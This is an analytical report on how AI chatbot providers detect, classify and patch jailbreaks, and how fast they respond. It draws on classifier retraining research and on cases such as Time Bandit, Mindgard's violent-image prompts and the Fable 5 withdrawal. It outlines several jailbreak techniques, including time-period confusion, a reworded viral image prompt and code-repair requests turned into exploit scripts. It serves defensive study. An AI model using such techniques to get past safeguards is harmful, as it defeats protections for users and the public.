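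The researchers added about 900 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. They rejected most of the candidates they checked, many of which were long role plays written for a single purpose that couldn't be combined with a different payload. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, which came from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly every jailbreak has its own payload, so a classifier can't succeed just by memorising harmful questions.

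### What happened to a classifier without updates

Piet and colleagues first trained a classifier on one month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. They attribute the increase to gradual changes in the prompts, as providers trained their models against known jailbreaks and users came up with new ones.

Even at the end, though, the old classifier caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks, so most of the December jailbreaks must have resembled those from the first month. Some were probably identical apart from the payload. The 3,000 simulated uses came from only 76 prompts, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average. A classifier can recognise a prompt's thirtieth appearance much more easily than its first, but the overall miss rate doesn't separate the two.

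The classifier may also have had an advantage that no provider had in early 2023. It is based on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, and that model's training text may well have included public jailbreak prompts from 2023. If so, some of the "new" prompts were not entirely new to the classifier.

### One week of retraining

Having people label each week's prompts to train the classifier is expensive. Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month of data, and the classifier labelled the later prompts itself.

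Each week, the current classifier labels every prompt that arrives, on average about 90 jailbreaks and 450 harmless requests in this dataset. At the end of the week, a program adds all these prompts to the training data and treats the classifier's labels as correct, without anyone checking them. It then trains a new classifier on everything collected so far, including the original month, and uses that one for the following week.

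This can work because a reworded prompt is usually similar enough to older ones for the current classifier to detect. Training on the new wording then helps the next classifier detect the next rewording. But when the classifier misses a prompt, the program labels it harmless, and the next classifier learns to let it through.

The table shows how the share of jailbreaks missed varies with how much data people labelled at the start and how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

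| Labelled at the start | False-alarm rate | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

When the classifier started with a month of labelled data, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as using human ones. Its labels were much less reliable when it started with only a week of data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, retraining on these labels seemed to do slightly worse than not retraining. That difference may be chance, because the researchers ran the comparison only once and results without retraining varied by a couple of points in their repeated runs.

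The amount of starting data mattered more than the frequency of updates. After a full month of labelled data, a classifier retrained monthly missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the final month, the same as one retrained weekly. After only one week of labelled data, retraining every two months was no better than never retraining, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by keeping only the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about, but this raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%.

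Harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks in real use, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can mean many false alarms. If one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a classifier with the best results in the table would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a million messages. It would also block 999 harmless messages, about half of everything it blocked.

### Looking for harmful answers

Retraining a classifier on its own labels can't help it catch a jailbreak too unusual for it to recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded.

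The method first picks out conversations in which the chatbot gave a harmful answer. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak prompt from its payload, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The system combines the prompt with ten other payloads, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model, Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It requires different kinds because a long role play may lead the model to ignore the new payload and repeat its first answer, in which case the prompt is not reusable.

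Active monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It did worse overall than the retrained classifier but much better on two kinds of automated attack missing from the dataset. Among attacks that produced harmful answers, it detected 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the classifier detected 10% and 14%.

Active monitoring begins only after a chatbot gives a harmful answer, so it can't stop a prompt from working the first time. It can alert the provider's staff, who can then add the prompt to the classifier's training data. The ten trial payloads also give a rough measure of whether a prompt still works, which votes don't, although the test runs on Mistral rather than the provider's own chatbot.

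### How far the results apply

These results all come from past data. The study covered only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many payloads. Jailbreaks spread over several messages may change faster or slower.

They also assumed that attackers don't know about the classifier or try to get around it. The users of Jailbreak Chat in 2023 were adapting to OpenAI's defences and had never encountered this classifier. If a provider had used it, people whose prompts it blocked would have kept rewording them until one got through. The prompts would probably have changed more quickly, and the classifier would have mislabelled more of them. The weekly results are therefore likely to be a best case.

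*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for sudden changes in attacks. It goes off when incoming attacks differ enough from known ones that the provider should recalibrate its defences.

### Learning from one example

Weekly retraining needs a steady supply of prompts, but a provider may have seen a new jailbreak only once. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) covers this situation, using six jailbreak strategies and three chatbot models. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each strategy. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations to train the defence.

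The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% for attacks that used modified versions of them. The success rate across both groups averaged 12% when the classifier was retrained without imitations of known attacks, and about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

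Another defence automatically generated text patterns to search for. It did nearly as well on the original strategies but much worse on the modified ones. This is direct evidence that a fix tied closely to a prompt's wording can miss the next version.

"Rapid" here refers to the number of examples a defence needs. The researchers did not measure how long a company would take to release the defence. They assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them. They also warned that the approach is inadequate if a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because the defence can learn from an attack only after it has succeeded at least once.

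Later research systems automate more of the work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that updates its store of known attacks on a schedule the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and searches for new papers about jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a classifier updated for one attack after another blocked 98% of attacks on average. The test after each update used the attack the classifier had just learned, so the score doesn't show how well it would block the next one.

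### What Anthropic could do in a test

Anthropic has adopted jailbreak proliferation for the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. A language model generates training examples for these classifiers from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this method lets developers produce large amounts of training data and update the classifiers for new threats.

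Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had asked to break its defences. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated imitations of the earlier half and trained a classifier on the imitations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days longer.

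The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On a set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology would probably fix this. Ordinary users ask far fewer questions of this kind, so false alarms would have risen less in everyday use.

This test is more realistic than one with randomly mixed prompts, because it used attacks that came later than the classifier's training data. But all the prompts came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outside the programme would.

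Anthropic's plans allow much more time than the test took. The company says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack could take weeks or months. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of "within days to weeks", depending partly on how serious the threat is. Since the training itself takes less than an hour, most of the time in a fast fix probably goes to deciding what to do, checking the result and releasing it.

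Anthropic also predicted that the public would have access to a highly effective jailbreak, one that worked on most questions about these weapons, on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each such jailbreak lasted five days, the prediction would hold only if a new one appeared no more than once every 25 to 50 days. Anthropic made the prediction before the classifiers had been in general use and based it partly on how hard earlier versions had been to break. In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four managed all eight.

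### What companies have done in live products

The most detailed account of routine updates comes from Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a classifier to businesses running their own chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor used to handle each new threat by hand. Staff took from a few days to a couple of weeks to find the attack, label fresh examples and retrain the classifier. They could deal with only three or four new threats a month.

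Since April 2026, Sangfor has automated most of this. Its security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, check them and focus the training on cases the current classifier gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

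Half of the training examples are harmless, and for a new jailbreak technique they include harmless requests written in the same unusual style. The classifier learns from these not to block a message for its style alone. Without such examples, it might refuse harmless questions too, as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did.

These are real updates to a product, but the figures come from the company that sells it, and several of the researchers work there. Only three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examine closely are jailbreak techniques. The other three are topics that the classifier hadn't previously covered. The process also begins only when staff have confirmed a threat, so 16 to 24 hours is presumably the time from confirmation to a new classifier, and a prompt could circulate for weeks before that.

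Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is one of the few defences from a major chatbot provider whose training time can be estimated from published dates. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, and that Anthropic had trained the classifier by then. If work began when the controls took effect, it took at most 18 days. Anthropic doesn't say which day it finished, and because the model was offline, the 18 days may mostly reflect negotiations with the government.

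Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the reported technique has had some outside checking. The company says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but it doesn't publish their measurements.

Anthropic says the fix blocked more everyday coding and debugging because the reported technique had got the model to do routine defensive security work, which is close to what many programmers ask for. The company also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

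A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate across all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a system that refused only 0.05% of requests in real use, or one in 2,000. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and sends only suspicious conversations to one that uses more. But an average over all traffic can hide a high rate among users whose work resembles the forbidden topic, and the 0.05% figure does not show how many extra refusals an urgent update would cause.

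Providers can also correct false alarms with later updates. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a change that cut the number of times biology questions sent users to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The change came about two months after Fable 5's first release on 9 June, including the weeks when the model was offline.

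## How quickly have providers responded to public jailbreaks, and what does the timing reveal?

In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, responses ranged from withdrawing a model within hours of a government order to leaving a jailbreak working more than six weeks after a report. Training a classifier can take less than a day, so the longer delays must have other causes, which the published dates rarely show. The dates come from individual disclosures, most of which reached the press because something had gone wrong, so they provide little evidence of how providers handle an ordinary report.

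### Time Bandit

In November 2024 the AI researcher David Kuszmar found that he could get ChatGPT's GPT-4o model to discuss forbidden topics by making it unclear which period of history the conversation was set in. The technique, called Time Bandit, takes several messages, so it is less convenient to share than a single block of text like DAN.

Kuszmar had trouble reporting the jailbreak. He contacted OpenAI soon after the discovery, and the company referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks, so he may have had no proper way to report one there. The security news site BleepingComputer tried to reach OpenAI for him in December and got no response, according to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox.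 BleepingComputer then referred him to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for software flaws sponsored by the US government.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its report 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, according to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the problem, but not when or how. OpenAI's statement thanked CERT/CC for the disclosure and didn't mention a specific fix. SC Media reported that BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still working on the morning of publication.

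Both accounts could be true, because a mitigation may only make a jailbreak succeed less often. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the tester's message for violating OpenAI's policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Some part of the system had evidently detected the violation without stopping the model from replying. If OpenAI's mitigation was a filter of this kind, it could have been in place while the jailbreak still worked.

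The date of the fix is still missing from the public record. On 27 July 2026, CERT/CC re-released a machine-readable version of its note, which contains the same undated sentence about mitigation.

Time Bandit worked for at least two months after Kuszmar found it, but the technique became public only on the day of the last dated test. The dates therefore show that OpenAI was slow to deal with a private report, but not how long the jailbreak kept working after it became public.

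### One prompt on two image generators

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found a different kind of jailbreak in early May 2026. People were sharing a prompt that made ChatGPT produce odd, funny pictures. Mindgard changed a word or two and got graphic images of violence and sexual abuse instead. The altered prompt never asked for such content, whereas users in 2023 combined jailbreak prompts with a separate request for prohibited content.

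Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reprints the BBC's June 2026 report on the case. Mindgard told OpenAI about the prompt in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that users could easily get round the block. OpenAI took more action after the BBC contacted it, and said it had investigated "this trend" and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes to the prompt and still got disturbing images.

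OpenAI's reference to a trend suggests that it was reacting to the viral prompt, which its staff could have noticed without Mindgard's help. It isn't clear whether anyone at the company had read the May report by then.

Mindgard was still waiting for a satisfactory fix when it published *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* on 14 July. It suspects that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such images. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits the results. The BBC understood that OpenAI was still adding protections at the time of the BBC's report, so Mindgard may also have tested an unfinished fix.

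Mindgard had earlier found a way to make ChatGPT put real people's faces into nude images. After OpenAI said it had fixed this, the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method.

On 11 June, Mindgard found that the altered prompt also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. It reported this the next day and published 32 days later. Its timeline lists no response except an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) appeared the same day. Its reporter had reviewed the prompt, but Mindgard ran the tests, as well as the retests on ChatGPT. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from showing that fixes fail, although the BBC saw some of the images.

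### Fable 5 and the government order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Within days, the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of its answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and credited a method that used several AI agents. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The security expert Schneier (2026) disagreed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Whether the first jailbreak took a few days or longer therefore depends on the definition used.

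The evidence points to a different jailbreak from Pliny's as the cause of what happened next, although Hall, who works for 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of AI flaws, blames Pliny's post. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events partly from unnamed sources. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did that day.

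On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later.

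The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and officials were unhappy about how many organisations had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon researchers' report. She runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Fortune (2026) and Anthropic attribute the report to Amazon, though The Atlantic called it the White House's report.

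In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended". Willison quotes that passage and Moussouris's statement that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Moussouris argues that Anthropic can't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

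Anthropic describes the result slightly differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, because checking a security fix often means trying the attack it is supposed to prevent. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

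Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but neither the report nor the government's analysis is public. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and Moussouris had signed an open letter against the export controls. Still, the detailed evidence available suggests that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

Even so, the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour. Her prediction and the 99% figure can both be right, because the classifier also blocks legitimate coding work more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this is exactly the harm she had warned about. Anthropic lists debugging and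 repairing simple or known flaws among the uses that the classifiers aren't meant to block.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, so the government relied on limiting who could use it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards.

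### Known jailbreaks on three Claude models

Anthropic may have made more progress against jailbreaks in its ordinary model releases than in this emergency. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports what happened when 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three successive Claude models:

| Claude model | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks still working | 130 | 91 | at least 11 |

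The number fell by 30% from the first model to the second and by up to 88% from the second to the third. This is one of the few replay tests on recent closed models, and it suggests that many jailbreaks stop working when a provider releases a new model.

The figures are hard to interpret beyond that. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, say whether it was the same each time, or define what counts as working. He says the Fable 5 test was cut short when Anthropic withdrew the model, which is why he calls 11 a minimum, but 0DIN had about three days and he doesn't say how much of the catalogue it tested. The catalogue comes from a bounty programme, so some of the jailbreaks may never have been public. 0DIN also sells a scanner that runs tests like these, so it has a reason to stress that some jailbreaks always survive.

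### The dates compared

"Unknown" in this table means that no date or result appears in the published accounts described above.

| Case | Found | Reported to the provider | Made public | Provider's reply | Claimed fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit, ChatGPT | November 2024 | Soon afterwards, exact date unknown; through CERT/CC on 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | Referral to Bugcrowd; later a statement, date unknown | Mitigation, date unknown | BleepingComputer: still worked on 30 January 2025 |
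| Violent images, ChatGPT | Early May 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | Automated; later a statement to the BBC | More safeguards by June 2026, exact date unknown | Mindgard: variants still worked; no independent retest known |
| Violent images, Grok | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Automated, 12 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon's technique, Fable 5 | Between 9 and 11 June 2026 | Promptly, exact date unknown | 12 June 2026, in outline | Statement and withdrawal of the model, 12 June 2026 | New classifier by 30 June 2026 | US government researchers, date and figures unknown |
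| Pliny's claim, Fable 5 | Between 9 and 12 June 2026 | Unknown | Between 9 and 12 June 2026 | Denial that it was a jailbreak | None claimed | Unknown |

For the two ChatGPT cases, the dates give only a minimum response time. OpenAI knew about Time Bandit by 16 December 2024, and the jailbreak still worked 45 days later. It had Mindgard's report by 31 May 2026, and Mindgard was still waiting for a satisfactory fix 44 days later. OpenAI may have blocked the original wording of the image prompt much sooner.

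Anyone who knew Amazon's technique could use it on Fable 5 for less than four days, because Anthropic then took the model offline. The repair took up to three weeks. A provider that kept its model running during a repair of that length would leave the technique usable for several times as long.

### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

Kuszmar and Mindgard both struggled to get a person at OpenAI to respond, and the company's general bounty programmes still exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic pays for some, under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted applicants get free access to a version of its latest model with the classifiers live at the time, so their results should be closer to what users experience than tests on a model snapshot without classifiers.

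Anthropic's programme is narrow. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests, and judges each jailbreak by how much detailed help it extracts on a set of harmful biology questions. One of its stated aims is to provide a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but the payment is for novel ones, so someone who reports a prompt copied from a forum may get nothing.

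Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from revealing, without Anthropic's consent, any jailbreak they found, even after the company has resolved it. The agreement keeps jailbreaks that still work away from people who would misuse them, but it also hides successful fixes. The terms set no deadline for Anthropic to reply or to fix a jailbreak.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened another channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials could test them. The government would then have a much better record of response times than the public has.

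### Which jailbreaks are urgent?

Anthropic argued in its statement of 12 June that if providers had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Providers also have to weigh each fix against the harmless requests it would block. Both are reasons to rank jailbreaks by severity, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for those involving cybersecurity, with help from partners in its Mythos access programme. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it.

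The scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. It depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated informational and scoring stops. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

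The last score matters most for public prompts. A jailbreak already online gets the maximum, while one a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. Posting a prompt should therefore make a provider treat it as more urgent, provided the prompt gives attackers something new.

The first score, by contrast, can fall as a prompt gets older. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. By this logic, a provider could reasonably leave an old but working jailbreak unpatched because weaker models can now do what it unlocks.

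Amazon's technique would presumably have scored zero too, given Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same. Yet it led to a new classifier and the withdrawal of two models within three weeks. Anthropic wrote the scale after this dispute and has an interest in a scale that supports its position. The draft sets no deadlines, though Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying preliminary measures for the most severe jailbreaks.

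### What the timing shows about providers

In both ChatGPT cases, the person who found the jailbreak wrote to OpenAI and got no substantive reply, but an intermediary (CERT/CC in one case, the BBC in the other) did get one. The strongest conclusion is therefore about OpenAI's reporting channels, and it holds regardless of what the company's engineers were doing at the time.

It is much harder to show that publicity caused the fixes. OpenAI announced more safeguards after the BBC's call, but companies often comment on a problem only when a reporter asks, so their statements tend to follow press enquiries even if work began earlier. Mindgard itself reports what it believes was an earlier attempt to block the prompt. The automated replies from OpenAI and SpaceXAI show only that the messages arrived. Somebody may have read the messages that day and decided other problems were more urgent.

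The Fable 5 case shows how fast a provider can act under a government order, but not what Anthropic would have done on its own. The company had the finding before the order and considered it minor, so it might otherwise have left the behaviour alone or dealt with it in a routine update weeks later. Its repair time would also be an unfair benchmark for other companies, because few have two flagship models offline and a government waiting for a single classifier.

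Release schedules also distort the timing. Suppose a provider updates its model on the first of each month and includes every finished fix. A jailbreak reported on 2 June could last 29 days and one reported on 30 June could last one day, even if both took the same amount of work to fix. The safeguard that appeared in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 could have been ready well before that release. A change of model can also stop a prompt that nobody at the company has seen. When OpenAI switched the general GPT-3.5 name to a different version in February 2024, the model's answers changed abruptly. An outsider could easily mistake a side effect of such a switch for a quick response to a jailbreak.

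Cases that reach the press are also a biased sample. Suppose a provider receives 100 reports, fixes 90 within a week and leaves ten open for months. Journalists hear about five of the slow cases, because the finders are frustrated, but only one of the quick ones. Five of the six published cases, or 83%, would then be slow, although the true share is 10%. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement would make this bias worse by keeping successful repairs out of the news. Published cases therefore can't establish the real share of slow fixes, which could just as well be high, since people who get no reply may give up.

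A provider could settle much of this by publishing the dates when it received each jailbreak report, confirmed the problem and released the fix. Publishing these dates would not help anyone revive the prompt. People who report jailbreaks could find the fix date themselves by testing the prompt at regular intervals from the day they report it. Willison's script dated the withdrawal of Fable 5 to within about a minute, but a jailbreak that works only some of the time would need many attempts at each check.
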